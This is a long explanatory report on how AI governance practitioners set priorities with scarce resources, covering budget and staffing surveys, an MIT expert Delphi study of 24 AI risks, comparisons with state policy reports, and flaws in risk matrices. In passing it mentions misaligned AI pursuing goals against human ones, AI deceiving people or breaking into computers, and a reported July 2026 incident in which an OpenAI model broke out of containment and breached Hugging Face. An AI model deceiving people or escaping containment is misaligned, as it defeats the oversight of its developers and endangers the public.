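# How AI governance practitioners set priorities under limited resources

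## Who sets priorities in AI governance, and what is scarce

AI governance is the work of shaping the rules, policies and internal controls for how people build and use artificial intelligence. It includes legislation, technical standards, the testing of new models, companies' reviews of their own products, and the grants that fund some of this work. AI governance practitioners are the people who do this work for a living. They face far more possible harms and proposed remedies than they can deal with, so they have to decide how much time, if any, to give each problem.

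### The four groups

Policy and advocacy organisations (think tanks, campaign groups, research nonprofits) try to change what governments and companies do. They choose between issues, between proposals on the same issue, and between audiences such as a legislature, a ministry, a standards committee or the press. They cannot adopt proposals themselves, so even a good one achieves little until somebody with authority takes it up.

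Funders, mainly foundations and individual donors, choose between grants. Their decisions come before everyone else's, because a foundation that pays for three years of work on AI and elections sets much of the agenda of the group that takes the money. Funders also choose between people, because they cannot fund even an important cause without a capable applicant.

Company governance teams choose which of their employer's AI projects to examine, and how closely. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* from IAPP, a professional association with roots in privacy, describes how two firms do this. At Mastercard, a small core team screens AI initiatives across the company and concentrates on those that use personal information or could affect people, society or the firm's reputation. Anything potentially high-risk goes to a council of senior leaders. Boston Consulting Group sketches the risks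 before a project starts and does a full impact assessment once it goes ahead. Its high-risk category covers the uses the law defines as high-risk and others the firm has added, such as those that may involve children.

It is less clear who has the final say inside a company. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a survey of 514 corporate security chiefs. Between 15% and 19% of them, depending on company size, said that no single executive was accountable for AI governance. At companies with revenue under $1 billion, 26% said that they held the main responsibility themselves. In the survey behind the IAPP report, the security function led at only 5% of organisations, and privacy led at 22%. The two surveys differed in their questions and respondents, but surveys run by a profession seem more likely to find that profession in charge.

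Regulators and public institutes choose which rules to draft first, which firms to investigate and which systems to test. Statutes set some of these priorities, and elected governments can change much of the rest. In July 2025 the White House told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical guidance, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework. NIST notes this instruction at the top of the framework document.

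### How long the list is

The best-known inventory of AI risks is the AI Risk Repository, a public database at MIT. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) built it by extracting 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. They classified each risk by cause and by effect. The classification by cause records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after the system goes into use. The classification by effect has seven broad domains, which MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* divides into 24 subdomains, such as "false or misleading information".

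The list contained 777 risks from 43 frameworks in an early account by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (IDE). By the end of 2025 it had passed 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). Most of that growth need not mean that the world became more dangerous, since the researchers were reading more documents. Many of the 1,725 entries also overlap. Writers on AI risk use the same word for different problems and different words for the same one, which is why Slattery and colleagues compiled the database. The 24 subdomains are a better guide to how many distinct concerns a practitioner has to weigh. The database does not rank the risks by importance, so Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) set out to do so by polling experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

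### How small the means are

Figures on AI governance budgets come almost entirely from companies and other organisations that govern their own use of AI. The fullest set comes from the IAPP's spring 2024 survey, which had 671 respondents in 45 countries and territories. Of these, 64% called their organisation's AI governance budget insufficient for its obligations and objectives, and 18% called it sufficient. Where the privacy or legal department led on AI governance, about two thirds of organisations had less than $100,000 for it.

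Staffing followed the same pattern. Respondents expected to need an average of 9.8 people on AI governance over the following year. A few very large employers raise that average, and 78% of respondents gave a figure between one and ten. Only 10 of the 671 said they would need nobody more, but 8% of organisations were recruiting an AI governance professional at the time. Transfers from neighbouring departments, which the report's case studies describe as common, probably explain some of the difference.

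These numbers warrant some caution because they are more than two years old, and both the IAPP and its co-publisher, the software firm Credo AI, sell services to the profession. People also have an incentive to rate their own budgets as too small.

More recent figures exist for privacy teams, which many organisations have also made responsible for AI governance. ISACA (2026), an association for people in information security, audit and privacy, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals in September 2025 (IDM, *Budget Cuts Hit Privacy Teams Hard*, 2026). The median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year, 43% of respondents called their budget underfunded, and half expected it to fall in the next twelve months. IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (2024) put the median privacy budget at $375,000, unchanged for the third year running. A typical team in this population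 therefore has about five people, a budget of roughly that size, and a share of AI governance on top of its existing work. None of these surveys covers policy organisations, funders or regulators, and there is no good reason to assume that their resources are similar.

### What exactly runs short

The limited resources in AI governance include at least staff time, money, expertise, political access and the attention of decision makers, and it is hard to convert one into another.

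A larger budget can buy more staff time, though with a delay, and seems to ease the shortage. In the IAPP survey, 31% of respondents with more than $5 million for AI governance called the budget insufficient, compared with 70% of those with between $100,000 and $1 million. But budget constraints came well down the list of difficulties that the same respondents named. They were mentioned by 32%, while 49% mentioned a lack of understanding of AI and its underlying technologies, and 49% said that their organisation did not understand its compliance obligations. A larger budget helps with either of those problems only after the organisation has found or trained someone who knows the subject.

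Teams need different kinds of expertise, and a lawyer cannot fill a technical vacancy. ISACA found that 47% of respondents thought their technical privacy roles were understaffed, and 37% thought the same of legal and compliance roles. Nearly half of the teams were retraining staff from other fields, which takes months and uses up the time of the specialists who are in short supply.

Political access means being able to reach decision-makers and have them listen. It depends on trust and on having been useful before. A donor who pays for an office near a parliament still cannot buy the ten years of acquaintance that get a call returned during the last week of negotiations on a bill. Access also tends to belong to individuals, so an organisation can lose most of it when one person resigns.

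Unlike everything else on the list, the attention of decision makers is something practitioners do not own. A minister, committee chair or board has limited hours, and every group with a proposal competes for them, allies included. Approval in principle is no substitute for that time. Only 10% of IAPP's respondents complained of a lack of board support, but 35% said that AI governance had too little representation at senior level and 31% that competing priorities drew effort away from it. Executives also have to weigh AI against cybersecurity, supply chain and other risks. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces draft guidance for this situation, which advises organisations to express technology risks in common financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can divide resources among them. An organisation that responds to a shortage of attention by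 hiring more analysts may make the shortage worse, because the analysts will write more briefings for the same people to read.

By late 2026 AI tools have begun to change one part of this picture. Saeri and colleagues used language models to help summarise their experts' written comments, help with the analysis code and edit the manuscript, then checked the results themselves. In August 2026 NIST published a draft guide to using AI for analysis and reporting under its cybersecurity framework (Vance, 2026, *NIST Releases Draft AI Guide for CSF Analysis*). The share of privacy professionals with no plans to use AI for privacy tasks fell from 36% in 2024 to 26% in the latest ISACA survey. This is evidence of use, not of how many hours or dollars the tools save. They are most likely to reduce the staff time spent on reading, summarising, drafting and routine coding, along with some of the expertise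 those tasks used to require. They seem unlikely to make a committee chair's time less scarce, because if everyone can draft a consultation response in a morning, the chair will probably receive more of them.

### Triage

Triage, a term from emergency medicine, means deciding how much attention each problem gets when nobody can deal fully with all of them. NIST applied the idea in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI systems. NIST's *Framing Risk* notes that some incidents and failures will happen whatever an organisation does, so managers who expect to eliminate risk altogether may allocate resources in a way that "makes risk triage inefficient or impractical or wastes scarce resources".

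To set priorities, an organisation estimates the risk of each AI system in the setting where people will use it. NIST treats risk as a combination of how probable a harmful event is and how bad it would be. The highest risks get the most urgent and thorough treatment, and low risks can wait. If severe harm is already occurring, or a catastrophic risk is present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the problem. For a rough initial ordering, NIST suggests putting systems that learned from personal data, or whose outputs affect people, ahead of systems that exchange only non-sensitive data with other machines. It also advises reassessing priorities repeatedly, because a system with no direct human users can still cause harm downstream. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable. *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale,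 2026) reports that a draft second version, out for comment in December 2026, keeps the overall structure.

NIST has also had to triage its own work. It runs a public database of software vulnerabilities and now gives priority for fuller analysis to flaws that pose a broad systemic risk, flaws in software that the federal government uses and flaws that attackers already exploit. Corporate Compliance Insights accepts that this may be reasonable given NIST's workload, but points out that a flaw outside the criteria can still affect the one application a particular company depends on. When a public body triages its work, those who relied on it have to sort through the rest themselves.

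### Opportunity cost in a five-person organisation

Consider an invented policy organisation with five staff. After holidays, training and administration each has 200 working days a year, so the organisation has 1,000. Spread evenly over the Repository's 24 subdomains, that comes to about 42 days each, or two months of one person's time on all the risks to privacy, two months on weapons and cyberattacks, and so on. The staff have instead narrowed the field to five possible campaigns:

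- a law that obliges AI developers to report serious incidents to a public authority;
- compulsory outside audits of the most capable models before release;
- a larger budget for the public institute that tests such models;
- limits on automated decisions in hiring;
- a duty on online platforms to act against AI-generated impersonation used in fraud.

An even split gives each campaign 200 days, the equivalent of one person. But the 1,000 days are not interchangeable. If only one of the five staff members is a former machine-learning engineer and every campaign needs 60 days of technical work, that person has 200 days to do 300 days of work. Lawyers or writers with spare time can't do it instead.

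Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of the same time, money or access. If the organisation puts 300 days into the audit campaign, the opportunity cost is what those days would have achieved in the best of the other four campaigns. The value of all four isn't added together, because staff could not have spent the same days on each of them. A campaign can therefore succeed and do good but still be the wrong choice, if another would have done more good with the same resources.

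Ranking risks is different from ranking work on them, because the largest risk is not always the one that more work would reduce most. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that dangerous failures of the most capable models carry an expected harm (probability multiplied by size) of 1,000 units, and that unfair automated hiring carries 200. A ranking of the risks puts the models first. Suppose also that many well-staffed groups already press for audits of the models, while hardly anyone works on hiring rules. Another 300 days of work on audits might lower the larger harm by 0.1%, or 1 unit, while 300 days on hiring rules might lower the smaller harm by 2%, or 4 units. A ranking of the work then puts hiring first, though other numbers could reverse that order.

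Much official guidance nonetheless starts from the size of each risk. Saeri and colleagues summarise the international risk management standard, ISO 31000, as advising organisations to rank risks by expected harm (impact weighted by likelihood) and then allocate effort in proportion. Under that rule, the five-person organisation would spend five times as many days on the models as on hiring. The rule makes more sense for a company, which has to answer for all the risks of its own systems and cannot count on outsiders to deal with those it neglects. A policy organisation works on the same risks as others in the field, so the value of its 300 days depends a good deal on what they are already doing.

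## Ranking risks by expert judgement

Practitioners who rank AI risks by expected harm can start from records of past losses when they estimate harm from fraud and cybercrime. They have much less evidence about AI systems that act against their developers' aims, or about a gradual concentration of power in a few companies, so they usually ask people who study these risks. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland used the Delphi method to survey experts on all 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository. They published the results in June 2026.

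### How the study worked

A Delphi study is a survey in several anonymous rounds. Experts first answer the questions alone and give their reasons. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, and each expert can revise their answers. Since nobody knows whose argument they are reading, status and the wish to conform should influence the experts less than they would in a meeting. The exchange can also clear up disagreements that exist only because people understood a question differently. The experts may still disagree at the end, but they will have a clearer view of where they really differ.

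Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 people in 37 countries. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Some responded to an invitation or a colleague's recommendation, and others volunteered through a public form. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 (20%) took part. Among those who gave their type of employer, 45% worked at universities, 5% in government and 4% (nine people) at the companies that build the most advanced AI.

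In September 2025 these experts gave their first ratings. In October they saw charts of everyone's answers and the written comments, and could change their own ratings. In November they could change them again after seeing October's results. The survey form already contained each person's earlier answers, which made it easier to keep a rating than to change it. 214 people (79%) completed all three rounds.

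No expert rated the severity of all 24 risks. Each rated only the areas they said they knew, so 163 people rated the lack of transparency in AI systems and only 34 rated environmental harm. This keeps people from guessing about subjects they have never studied. But comparing two risks also means comparing two groups of specialists, and people may well specialise in whatever already worries them most. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that this could have raised the ratings.

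### The severity scale

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely each level was to occur from that risk between 2025 and 2030, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with Queensland. Putting 20 points on the top level meant giving a 20% chance of catastrophe.

The scale defined each level in ten areas of harm. Three of them show how it worked:

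| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
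| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The other seven areas were infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, human rights and privacy. Catastrophic harm in any one area was enough, so a $100 billion financial loss with no deaths would count, as would a worldwide loss of privacy.

The financial column has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The team first set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, but the six experts who tested the survey found that too low because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. The team then raised the threshold to $100 billion without changing the level below it. The levels may also not be equivalent across columns. Saeri and colleagues concede that permanent authoritarian rule might belong nearer to 100 million deaths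 than to one million. The scale has no column for harm to AI systems themselves, so they left the risk to "AI welfare" out of their charts and warned readers not to take its low ratings as a sign that it is unimportant.

To get one number per risk, the team took a weighted average of the five levels. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives an example. If a risk has a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic harm, its mean severity is

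(0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55.

Mean severity differs from expected harm because it treats the steps between levels as equal, whereas in the financial column each level's upper limit is about a hundred times that of the level below. For example, consider two hypothetical risks, one certain to do substantial harm and the other with an even chance of doing negligible or catastrophic harm. Both have a mean severity of 3, but the first would cost at most $100 million, while the second would cost at least $50 billion on average. An organisation that wants to follow the ISO advice to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm therefore can't simply use these averages. If it cares most about the worst outcomes, the chance of catastrophe is probably the more useful figure.

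### What the panel concluded

The experts answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

Under business as usual, the average rating gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. These were the five with the highest mean severity:

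| Risk | Experts in this area | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

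"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers what AI systems can do, such as deceive people, design weapons or break into computers, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or a system with the wrong goals. An AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems to stay ahead. "False information" covers errors that AI systems spread inadvertently, while deliberate disinformation is a separate item on the list.

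With pragmatic mitigations, five of the 24 risks still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. The chance was 12% each for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm, and 11% each for power centralisation and for inequality and unemployment. None of the risks fell below 5%.

### Whether the results give an order of priority

Expert rankings give a rough grouping of risks at best. The five highest mean severities lie within 0.05 of each other on a five-point scale. If the average expert had moved five of the 100 points for false information up one severity level, its mean would have matched that of dangerous capabilities. Different wording in one cell of the severity scale could easily cause that shift.

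The chances of catastrophe are further apart, from 12.8% to 21.5%, but their intervals overlap, and a true panel average of 17% or 18% would be consistent with all five. The risks may still differ, and dangerous capabilities may well deserve a higher place than false information, but this table alone isn't enough reason to move staff from the third risk to the second. The intervals show only how much the average might change with a different draw of similar experts. They don't account for the possibility that the whole field is mistaken.

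The figures are more reliable for the coarser question of whether each value exceeds 10%. Four of the five intervals lie entirely above that threshold, all except the one for false information.

The order also depends on which measure is used to rank the risks. Experts put the chance of catastrophe from AI misalignment, meaning systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, at about 17% under business as usual. That is well above their estimate for false information, yet misalignment is not among the top five risks by mean severity. This is probably because they expected false information to do a lot of moderate harm and put relatively more of misalignment's probability at the extremes. An organisation that exists to prevent the worst outcomes would rank misalignment higher, but one responsible for everyday harms might not.

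Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to choose up to three risks that concerned them most from the full list. This is the only part of the study in which every expert compared all the risks, and it is close to the choice a practitioner has to make. Only 26.8% of the experts chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer. Power centralisation followed with 23.5%, disinformation with 22.1%, and loss of consensus reality (people no longer sharing a common picture of the facts) and dangerous capabilities with 21.6% each. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so the experts chose even the most common answer only about twice as often as chance would predict.

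Competitive dynamics and false information are among the five most severe risks but not among the five most common concerns. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked 8th by concern and 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues offer two explanations: risks outside a person's own field may seem more vivid, or the experts may care about things that the severity scale measures badly. The second seems plausible for overreliance, since a slow weakening of people's judgement and social ties is hard to measure in deaths and dollars.

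Some of the risks cause others. Peter Slattery, a co-author, told Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, that competitive dynamics is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". A race between developers causes harm largely through the dangerous systems they release, which the panel rated separately. A practitioner who works on the race is therefore working on several risks in the table at once, and a ranking that treats the risks as competing priorities does not show this.

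The panel agreed much more about who is exposed and who should act. For nearly every risk, the experts gave users and the affected public a median vulnerability of 4 or 5 out of 5. They rated the responsibility of general-purpose AI developers, and of governments, regulators and standards bodies, just as high. Agreement was strongest at the extremes. The team counted a consensus when at least 90% of ratings lay within one point of the median and most experts chose the median itself. The panel reached consensus on 81% of its "extremely vulnerable" ratings, compared with 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. These results are somewhat useful to an organisation choosing whom to lobby, though they give it little guidance on which risk to raise first.

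### What the mitigation scenario can tell a practitioner

Between the two scenarios, the chance of catastrophe fell by 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, by 9 for weapons and cyberattacks, and by 8 for misalignment. These are the largest falls in the study, but they may not measure how much good more work would do or show where effort should go.

Saeri and colleagues caution against this reading. The experts may have thought these risks easier to reduce, or may have known of measures already under way. But a risk that starts at 21% has more room to fall than one that starts at 10%, and the study's design cannot separate these explanations. The comparison also depends on whether the fall is measured in percentage points or as a share of the starting figure. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics fell by the same number of points, but that was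 a little under half of the starting figure for dangerous capabilities and well over half for competitive dynamics.

The scenario was also deliberately vague, because the team worried that a precise description, such as a percentage of national income, would push experts towards numbers whose meaning they could not judge. One expert may therefore have pictured a treaty and another a voluntary code. The team did not ask experts which measures would work, what they would cost or what side effects they would have.

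Even so, the second scenario changes the list. Neither environmental harm nor inequality and unemployment was in the top five by severity, but both are among the five risks that stay above 10% with mitigation. In their comments, the experts attribute this persistence to deep economic causes, such as the energy that large models consume and the advantages that owners of AI systems already have. Environmental harm's place on the list is based on the smallest group in the study, the 34 people who claimed expertise on it.

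### Disputes over the probabilities

People have challenged the estimate of a one-in-five chance of catastrophe within five years on several grounds, some of which Saeri and colleagues raise themselves. Their panelists were specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. The team chose specialists anyway because they thought generalists would struggle to tell 24 technical risks apart.

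Forecasting tournaments, in which participants estimate the probability of future events, have produced far lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues quote a range of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but point out that the tournaments defined catastrophe much more strictly. One tournament required 800 million deaths, while the Delphi scale required one million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Because of this difference, the tournaments neither confirm nor refute the panel's estimates. Saeri and colleagues add that their figures are within an order of magnitude of estimates on forecasting platforms, and cite a question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. But agreement within a factor of ten would allow a true value of 2% as well as 20%, and a funder might treat those two numbers very differently.

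*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes a more general criticism, and its subtitle calls such numbers speculation laundered "through pseudo-quantification". The essay is about existential risk, a more severe outcome than catastrophe as used in the Delphi study, but its criticism also applies wherever experts have no past frequencies to check their estimates against. Saeri and colleagues accept part of it. They describe their percentages as summaries of expert belief, not real-world frequencies, and 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold. Slattery told Burnham that the experts were pointing to what is "worth paying attention to now" and that nobody was saying these things would definitely happen.

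The team also compares the experts' estimates with limits on tolerable risk. The paper argues that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, citing guidelines from US agencies that manage dams. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), co-author Neil Thompson draws a comparison with nuclear power and aviation. Engineers in those fields can check at least some of their estimates against decades of failures, so a limit designed for such estimates does not transfer easily to numbers that summarize what experts believe.

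If experts overstated the risks, they probably did not overstate them all by the same factor, so the ranking could be wrong as well as the absolute levels. The experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe for risks without a historical record, which Saeri and colleagues say include misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation. Two of those three are in the top five, and exaggeration would be hardest to detect for the risks near the top.

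Another objection is that the experts' estimates may not show how much AI adds to each risk. In a comment on the online forum post announcing the results (Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*), Vasco Grilo asked how different the probabilities would be if they covered all sources of each harm, not only AI. Grilo suggested that if they would hardly change, AI might not have increased the dangers at all, and might only be associated with them because people now use it everywhere. Neither of the study's scenarios describes a world without AI, so the results cannot settle this. The objection matters most for long-standing problems such as cybercrime and inequality, where large losses would occur without AI and an expert has to decide how much of the total to attribute to it.

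The figures are also easy to misread when they are reported outside the paper. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", although a purely financial loss would have met the definition. It also wrongly presented the five risks with the highest mean severity as the five with the highest chance of catastrophe, a list that should include misalignment instead of false information. The University of Queensland (2026) announced that experts saw at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI, which sounds like a single overall estimate, but the experts gave no such estimate. MIT Sloan warns against combining the figures at all, because the categories overlap and one event could count under several of them. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10%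 chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%.

The ratings date from autumn 2025. In July 2026, according to Axios, an OpenAI model broke out of containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The same panel might now rate several of these risks differently.

### How the list changes with who is asked

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran a Policy Delphi study in Europe in mid-2024, reported in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). They distinguish this method, which sets out the range of positions on a question that has no single correct answer, from a conventional Delphi study, which works towards a group judgement. They invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Of these, 22 answered the first round and 19 the second. Only 12 answered both, so 29 people took part in total. The organisers used the second round to explore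 specific policies rather than to ask participants to refine their first answers, and they let new people join to widen the range of views.

When asked about risks to democratic societies, 55% of this panel chose the concentration of power, 46% disinformation, 41% algorithmic discrimination and 32% economic disruption. Several added that they worried more about near-term and medium-term harms to society than about long-term threats to human existence. The MIT panel also ranked power and disinformation high, but discrimination is not in its top five, and its leading concern, weapons, is not among the Europeans' main answers. The wording explains some of this difference, since people asked about democracy are likely to think of power and elections. The round also had only 22 people, so 55% is twelve of them and 41% is nine.

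Respondents on the European panel also objected when the first round asked them to rank lists of issues. They said that ranking was difficult and that many options seemed equally important, so Ojanen and colleagues dropped the ranking questions from the second round. The format affected the results. Several experts stressed in their comments that citizens should take part in AI governance, but citizen participation came last when the panel ranked its priorities.

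The panel agreed more about what would make regulation work. Asked what would keep the EU's AI Act effective as the technology changes, 84% rated sufficient resources for the enforcing authorities as somewhat or very important, more than for any other option. Only half said the same of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. Although 86% considered strong global institutions for AI by the end of the decade desirable, only 28% considered them likely. For a practitioner choosing a single campaign, these answers may be more useful than a ranking of risks, because they concern things a campaign could change.

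Elected officials and their advisers start from yet another list. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) is a study of US state policy. At the time, 31 states had set up committees to study AI, and 18 had published reports. The study recorded which of the Repository's 24 risks each report mentioned and compared the results with the research literature in the Repository, which then covered 65 documents.

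| Risk | Research literature | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 51% | 50% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Power centralisation | 41% | 16% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 57% | 16% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 25% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 19% | 5% |
| Misalignment | 48% | 0% |

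Researchers and state committees gave similar attention to discrimination and disinformation. They differed most over misalignment, which nearly half of the research documents discussed and no committee mentioned. Migineishvili and colleagues made 24 comparisons of individual risks using a lenient statistical test, so a few of the differences could be due to chance, but the gap on misalignment is too large for that.

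These percentages measure how often a risk comes up, not how serious anyone thinks it is. Migineishvili and colleagues point out that the comparison is also uneven, because the Repository's documents were chosen for their lists of risks, while the committees had broader tasks. Many committees wanted to attract investment or improve public services, and they generally wrote more about AI's benefits than its risks. A state can also do more about a biased hiring tool than about an international race between developers, which may explain some of the omissions. Who took part probably also affected which risks the committees covered. Of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's committee, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups.

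Even among researchers, how often a risk is mentioned is a poor guide to how severe it is rated. Only 19% of the research documents mentioned competitive dynamics and 25% mentioned dangerous capabilities, yet these two risks tied for the highest mean severity in the MIT study. Both Delphi panels included few company practitioners, whose priorities also differ.

An organisation that lobbies state legislatures could take the committees' silence on misalignment as a sign that nobody in the statehouse is working on a serious risk, or that legislators are not ready to hear about it. Its staff would have to talk to some legislators to find out which.

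## Scoring systems and screening rules

Few organisations can poll 272 experts before deciding which AI risks to deal with first. Most rely on a written procedure that their own staff can apply to each new risk or system, often within a day. The procedure may be a grid, a questionnaire that produces a points total, or a set of conditions that a risk must meet. It saves time by replacing one hard estimate with several easier ones, but people with an interest in the result can often work out which answers will produce the one they want.

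### The standard procedure

The usual order of work comes from ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the standard better known as ISO 31000. An organisation first decides what the exercise will cover and sets its risk criteria, the terms on which it will call a risk acceptable or not. Then it works through four steps:

1. Identify the risks, by listing what could go wrong and why.
2. Analyse each one, by estimating how likely it is and how bad the consequences would be.
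3. Evaluate the results against the criteria, which produces a ranking.
4. Treat the risks that need it, for instance by adding safeguards, dropping the project or accepting the risk.

ISO confirmed the 2018 edition in 2023 and has since marked it for revision. It is guidance, and organisations cannot get a certificate for following it.

The second and third steps usually rest on expected harm. Where a risk has several possible outcomes, the formula adds them up:

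expected harm = (probability of outcome 1 × its size) + (probability of outcome 2 × its size) + …

If an AI system has a 10% chance of causing a $1 million loss and a 1% chance of causing a $50 million loss, its expected harm is $100,000 + $500,000 = $600,000. Most of that comes from the less likely outcome, which a team would miss if it looked only at the typical failure.

The procedure leaves many decisions to whoever runs it. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the objectives are the organisation's own. Harm to outsiders therefore counts if the organisation has made avoiding it an objective, or if it leads to a fine, a lawsuit or lost customers. A company that wants a short list of high risks can define its objectives narrowly, or set its criteria after seeing the estimates.

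Some people object to scoring risk numerically at all. In *AI's Risky Business*, Budish (2021) found that, among some of the most significant sets of AI principles, nearly a third made risk central but none adequately explained how to measure it under uncertainty. Budish argues that calculation gives false certainty about a technology that changes quickly and affects populations differently, and that governance should rely more on discussion among the people concerned. The argument is strongest for harms such as unfairness, where people disagree about what the harm is. Budish accepts that this approach would be less predictable. It would probably also be slower, and a team with 80 systems to review would still have to decide which to discuss first.

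### How a risk matrix can reverse the order

Most teams rate each risk on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood and severity bands, rather than calculating expected harm. In a common version, each scale has five bands, and a risk's score is its likelihood band number multiplied by its severity band number.

Suppose a company measures probability from 0 to 1, and losses on a scale where 1 means $10 million. Each band is 0.2 wide. Risk A is a leak of customer records and risk B is a faulty pricing model, with invented figures:

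| | Probability | Loss | Bands | Matrix score | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.21 | 0.61 | 2 and 4 | 8 | 0.128 ($1.28 million) |
| Risk B | 0.39 | 0.59 | 2 and 3 | 6 | 0.230 ($2.30 million) |

The matrix ranks A above B, although B's expected harm is about 1.8 times as large. Both probabilities fall into the second band, so they get the same rating even though B is nearly twice as likely. The losses are almost identical but lie on either side of a boundary, so their ratings differ by a full level.

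Louis Anthony Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%. Many of the remaining pairs get the same score despite a large difference in risk. For example, in the bottom corner of the grid above, a risk with a probability and loss of 0.19 each has 361 times the expected harm of one with a probability and loss of 0.01 each, but both score 1.

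Cox also found that matrices can do worse than chance when probability and severity are negatively correlated, so that more severe risks tend to be less likely. For example, a grid with two bands on each side might rate a risk "low" if its probability and loss are both below 0.5, and "medium" if one of them is above. A risk with a probability and loss of 0.375 is then low, with an expected harm of 0.14, while a risk with a probability of 0.65 and a loss of 0.10 is medium, with an expected harm of only 0.065. Among risks whose probability and loss add up to 0.75, any risk rated low has a greater expected harm than any rated medium, so the grid orders every such pair wrongly, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. According to the blog Eight to Late (2009), which explains Cox's results for project managers, this kind of correlation is quite common. It seems likely in AI governance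 too, where the same list may contain frequent chatbot errors and rare catastrophes.

Multiplying band numbers can also misrank risks when each band covers a much wider range than the last, as in the financial column of the MIT panel's severity scale. Suppose a five-by-five matrix uses severity bands that rise a hundredfold and probability bands that rise tenfold. A risk in the lowest probability band and the highest severity band then has about a hundred times the expected harm of a risk in the middle band of each, but the matrix scores the first risk 5 and the second 9. An organisation that uses such a matrix will tend to rank catastrophic risks below moderate ones.

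Cox also found that when consequences are uncertain, two people can give opposite severity ratings to the same risk, because one may rate the most likely outcome of a system's failure and the other the worst. Another of Cox's results is that a category such as "high" is no basis for dividing a budget, since it doesn't include what a safeguard would cost or how much harm it would prevent. Cox concluded that people should use risk matrices with caution and explain the judgements built into them.

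### Why people still use matrices

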